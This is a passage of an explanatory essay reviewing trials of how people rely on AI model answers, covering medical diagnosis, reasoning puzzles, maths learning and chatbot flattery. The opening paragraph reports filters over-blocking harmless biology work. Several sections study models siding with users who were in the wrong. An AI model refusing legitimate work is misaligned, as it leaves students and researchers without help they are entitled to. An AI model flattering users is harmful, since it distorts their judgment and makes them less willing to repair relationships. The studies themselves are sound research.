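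Precaution also has drawbacks. By August 2026 Anthropic's filters were stopping so much harmless biology that the company cut the blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%, though it still barred sensitive work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Each mistaken block could delay a student or a researcher looking for a treatment, and no incident database records those losses either.

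Critics also argue that attention to hypothetical catastrophes draws attention away from harms that are already happening. They have a point about company commitments, since the safety policies that METR compared concentrate on catastrophes and leave out overreliance. Opus 5.5 improved in tests on biological weapons and got worse in tests on surveillance, as one would expect if a company worked hardest on the rarest danger. But these results cover only one model, and the same document reports that it did about as well as its predecessor in tests on child safety and mental health. Proving the critics' claim would require evidence that work on weapons had taken staff or money away from these other problems.

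It seems right to restrict help with biological weapons before anyone has used such help, because the harm could be enormous and irreversible. That doesn't justify weaker commitments on everyday harms. Conversations about suicide or stalking are common enough for a company to measure how often its chatbot gives dangerous help, so it could set a maximum rate and promise to delay the release of any model that exceeds it. For biological weapons, companies have to make such promises with much less evidence.

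## Trials of how people use wrong answers

Survey respondents can only report errors they noticed. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors, so they know which answers are wrong and can count how many people accept them. If they also choose at random who sees the errors, they can estimate what people would have done without them.

### How to measure reliance

As a rate, overreliance is the share of a model's wrong answers that a user accepts, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. Suppose a model answers 20 yes-or-no questions and gets 15 right. A user accepts 12 of the right answers and 4 of the 5 wrong ones:

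| Model's answers | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 15 right | 12 (she ends up right) | 3 (she ends up wrong) |
| 5 wrong | 4 (she ends up wrong) | 1 (she ends up right) |

Her overreliance is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and her underreliance is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. Because the questions are yes-or-no, she gets a question right when she rejects a wrong answer and wrong when she rejects a right one. She therefore gets 12 + 1 = 13 questions right, compared with 15 if she had accepted every answer.

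Her checking did more harm than good because she rejected three right answers and only one wrong one. On questions like these, a user can beat the model only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones, which gets harder as the model improves. If she rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates with a model that gets 19 out of 20 right, she would end up with about 15 right answers. A high rate of overreliance therefore doesn't prove that someone would have done better without the model.

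Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a model might have made the same mistake without it. Careful studies control for this by asking people for their own answer first or by including a group without a model. The resulting rates don't cover what a model leaves out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software didn't flag.

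### When patients leave things out

In 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues in which about 1,300 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models did well on the scenarios by themselves, but people who used the models did no better than the control group, who worked without them.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. These conversations show how the exchange fails, but 30 is too few to estimate how often the failure came from the participant or from the model.

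A researcher who tests a model without users can enter the whole scenario, while a patient types only what she thinks is important. If she mentions a pain in her calf but not the long flight she has just taken, the model may give sensible advice for a strained muscle when she has a blood clot. She could reasonably accept that advice because it fits what she typed. Overreliance and underreliance describe how people use a model's answer, so neither term covers a mistake she made before the model replied.

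Bean and colleagues' main result is that participants with a model did no better than the others. This is a good reason to distrust exam scores as a measure of how much a chatbot helps patients. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* notes that models such as GPT-4o get nearly perfect results in tests of medical knowledge, and that a strategy paper from Britain's National Health Service describes chatbots as a possible "new gateway to the healthcare system". Bean and colleagues conclude that the models aren't ready for direct patient care, though their result would be much more alarming if participants with a model had done worse than the others.

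### Doctors who got bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors spot medical errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half the doctors were offered the ordinary recommendations, and the other half were offered versions in which the researchers had put deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

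Doctors given the ordinary advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they appeared, doctors lost about 28 points on those cases.

The trial is strong evidence that doctors can still be misled by bad advice after a short course. It can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because every doctor had access to advice. The 50% error rate is also far higher than doctors would normally see, and doctors who saw errors that often would probably stop consulting the model.

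In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, in which any wrong answers were the model's own mistakes. They had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer multiple-choice questions alone, then see a model's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the improvement could have come from having a second look, since no group reconsidered its answers without the model.

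The doctors still did worse than the model. The study's counts imply that the model was right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other randomised trials of doctors with AI, the latest from 2026. Doctors with a model didn't clearly beat the model alone in any of them. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 didn't do significantly better than those with conventional resources.

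These trials use written cases in which someone has already examined the patient and noted what matters. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that collecting this information is a large part of a doctor's job, so the trials don't show that doctors should simply follow a model's advice.

### Following wrong answers in reasoning tests

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured overreliance directly, using trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

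In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others, each with a short justification. Those with access opened the chat for just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Overreliance was therefore about 80%, the same as in the 20-answer example, but underreliance was only about 7%.

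The 80% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right, compared with 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. People opened the chat only about half the time, so if it affected only those who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. So only about a third of those who followed a wrong answer would have got the question right without it.

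When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%, a gain of 25.2 points. The accuracy at which gains and losses cancel out is

14.3 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3) ≈ 36%

On these questions, even a chatbot that was wrong more than half the time could raise people's average scores. It wouldn't do so on questions that people usually get right by themselves, because they would have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones that the chatbot could lead them to change.

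People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers. The extra confidence may cause harm after the conversation ends, because someone who feels sure has little reason to ask a pharmacist or check a second source.

Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments. In one, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but didn't reliably change how well people told good advice from bad. In the other, some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right:

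| Share of answers correct | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With the reward and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still scored almost 19 points lower than people who had the same reward and worked without the chatbot, so even motivated people didn't check its answers enough.

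### Flattery and personal conflicts

Many questions that people ask chatbots have no correct answer that researchers can use as a standard. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied arguments between people and used other people's judgment as the standard instead. The study took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but eleven language models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

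Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how flattering replies affect people in a dispute. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Flattered participants rated themselves more "in the right" than the others did, by 62% and 43% in the experiments with imagined disputes and 25% in the one with real conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively.

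Each design makes up for a weakness in the others. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already decided who was at fault, so participants who became more convinced they were right were probably mistaken. Participants in the real disputes cared about the outcome, though some may have been right all along. The smaller effects in real conflicts are the better guide to everyday life, but they are effects on intentions, as nobody checked later whether participants had apologised.

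Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, and asked each person which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to an extra-flattering one and some to none. The ordinary chatbot made 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. If flattery pushes people to extremes, those inclined to give little should have given even less after the chat, and those inclined to give a lot should have given even more.

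People with opposite leanings who talked to the chatbot ended up closer together than those who had no chat, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected people to move further apart. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot also gave people facts and counterarguments they hadn't considered, and that people discounted some of its flattery.

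The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main comparison was with no chatbot. Both found that a more flattering version gave worse results than a less flattering one. An ordinary chatbot could therefore improve most decisions and still do worse than a less flattering one would. The subject also matters, because a person dividing up an investment wants the right answer, while someone who has just argued with his sister may mainly want to be told that she was at fault.

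The trials' results differ more on whether users like flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the flattering models more and preferred them, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. That version flattered users much more than models on the market do, so people may like flattery until it becomes obvious.

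### Weeks of daily use

Studying whether people become dependent on a chatbot takes more than one conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

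People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, spent less time with others and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is the trial's most quoted result, but the random assignment doesn't support it, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic and let participants choose how long to talk. The distress may have come first and caused the heavy use, as it may have in the lawsuits.

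In the randomised comparisons, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage disappeared with heavy use. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent than freely chosen ones. Across the whole sample, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did time spent with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both declines. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and most had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial is weak evidence about teenagers who talk to one for hours every night.

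In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to have no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people.

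A difference of 0.19 points is small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow or fade. Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is still worrying. People with the flattering chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap accounted for part of their lower satisfaction. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did more often said it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

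### Learning less from right answers

Correct answers from a model can do harm when people are supposed to learn to do the work themselves. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In the autumn of 2023, students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and the rest had no AI.

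During practice, GPT Base raised students' performance by 48% and GPT Tutor raised it by 127%. After the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI, according to the abstract quoted in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

This trial is some of the best evidence of harm from chatbots because it had random assignment, a group without AI and a test of what students could do afterwards. The students failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had, but a teacher who saw only their practice work would have thought they were doing very well. The 17% drop applies to the plain version of the tool, which suggests that a tool's design matters as much as its underlying model.

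It's less clear how far this extends. The trial covered about 15% of one year's maths curriculum, and students might have caught up later. FutureEd says the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking, but cautions that the paper doesn't settle how much learning they lose. Trained adults may have a related problem. Shaw and Nave cite research on doctors who used AI during endoscopy (examining the body with a small camera) and then did worse without it, though that software reads images and isn't a language model.

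### What reduces overreliance, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is for the model to express uncertainty. In the 20-answer example, suppose the model hedges on 4 of its 5 wrong answers and 3 of its 15 right ones, and the user rejects exactly those seven. She ends up with 12 + 4 = 16 right answers, one more than the model. If it hedges on only 2 of the wrong answers and on 6 of the right ones, she ends up with 9 + 2 = 11. Hedging helps only if the model does it mainly on its wrong answers. If it adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, users can't tell which ones to check.

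People can use sources to check a model's answers. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model was right on 92.9% of questions when at least one source supported its answer and 65.8% when none did, so the doctors were sensible to pay attention to the sources. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 34% of the time without a supportive source and 77% of the time with one.

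When the model was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have been persuaded by the answer first and then read the source generously. Even so, a source that seems to support a false answer is probably worse than no source.

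*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased overreliance. They reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem, as it is for a completed sudoku but not for an explanation of a rash. In one trial covered by *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

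Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model's explanation contradicted itself. They suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. This should be useful and inexpensive, but it can't catch a false answer whose explanation is consistent, and better models are likely to produce more of those.

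A stronger measure is to make people decide before they see the model's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce overreliance. This takes time, though people often use a model to save time, and it does little for a patient who has no idea what the answer might be. People also tend to skip checking when it is tedious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

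The combination of reward and feedback in Shaw and Nave's trial reduced both overreliance and underreliance. It works only where someone already knows the right answer and can reveal it immediately, so it suits training courses much better than real decisions.

None of these methods does much to counter flattery. Cheng and colleagues tried making the replies less warm and human, and telling people that an AI had written them, but neither change significantly reduced flattery's effect. The content of the advice has to change, and only the developer can do that on a large scale.

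### Would more accurate models solve the problem?

Most of these trials used models that were already old by late 2026, and there is good evidence that errors are becoming rarer. When models answered Chanda and colleagues' multiple-choice questions without access to sources, Gemma 3, the weakest model tested, was wrong 23.1% of the time and GPT-5 only 7.3%. An optimist could argue that rarer errors will do less harm however people behave.

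An accurate system can also help experts while rarely misleading them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), specialists examined lung tissue with an AI system that reads images. Of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, 477 changed from wrong to right, and in 12 the specialists adopted a harmful error from the system. But the system got most diagnoses right, so the low count doesn't show how often the specialists caught its errors.

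Many worry that people will check less as errors become rarer. How much this matters depends on how much they check now. Shaw and Nave's participants already accepted about 80% of wrong answers, so if they stopped checking completely, the number of errors they accepted would rise by only a quarter. A model with 20% fewer errors would offset that rise. With a larger reduction, people who check this little would accept fewer errors than before, even if they stopped checking.

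Experts have more to lose by always deferring to a model. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in 35% of the cases where they could have done so. If they always took the model's answer, that share would rise to 100%, and the model would have to make about 65% fewer errors to compensate. GPT-5 made 68% fewer errors than Gemma 3 on the multiple-choice questions and 63% fewer on open-ended questions from recent cases. An improvement that large would only roughly cancel out the loss of the doctors' checking.

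The evidence that people will check answers less is only indirect. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people presumably trust a more accurate model more. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly were, if anything, less easily misled by flattery than less frequent users. A better test would give some people a model that is wrong a quarter of the time and others one that is wrong 2% of the time, let both groups use it for several months, and then plant the same errors in both groups' answers.

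Accuracy also can't fix every problem in these trials. A better model could prompt a patient to say whether she has been on a long flight, which would help with the failure Bean and colleagues found. But a student could still copy the right answers from a perfect maths model and learn nothing.
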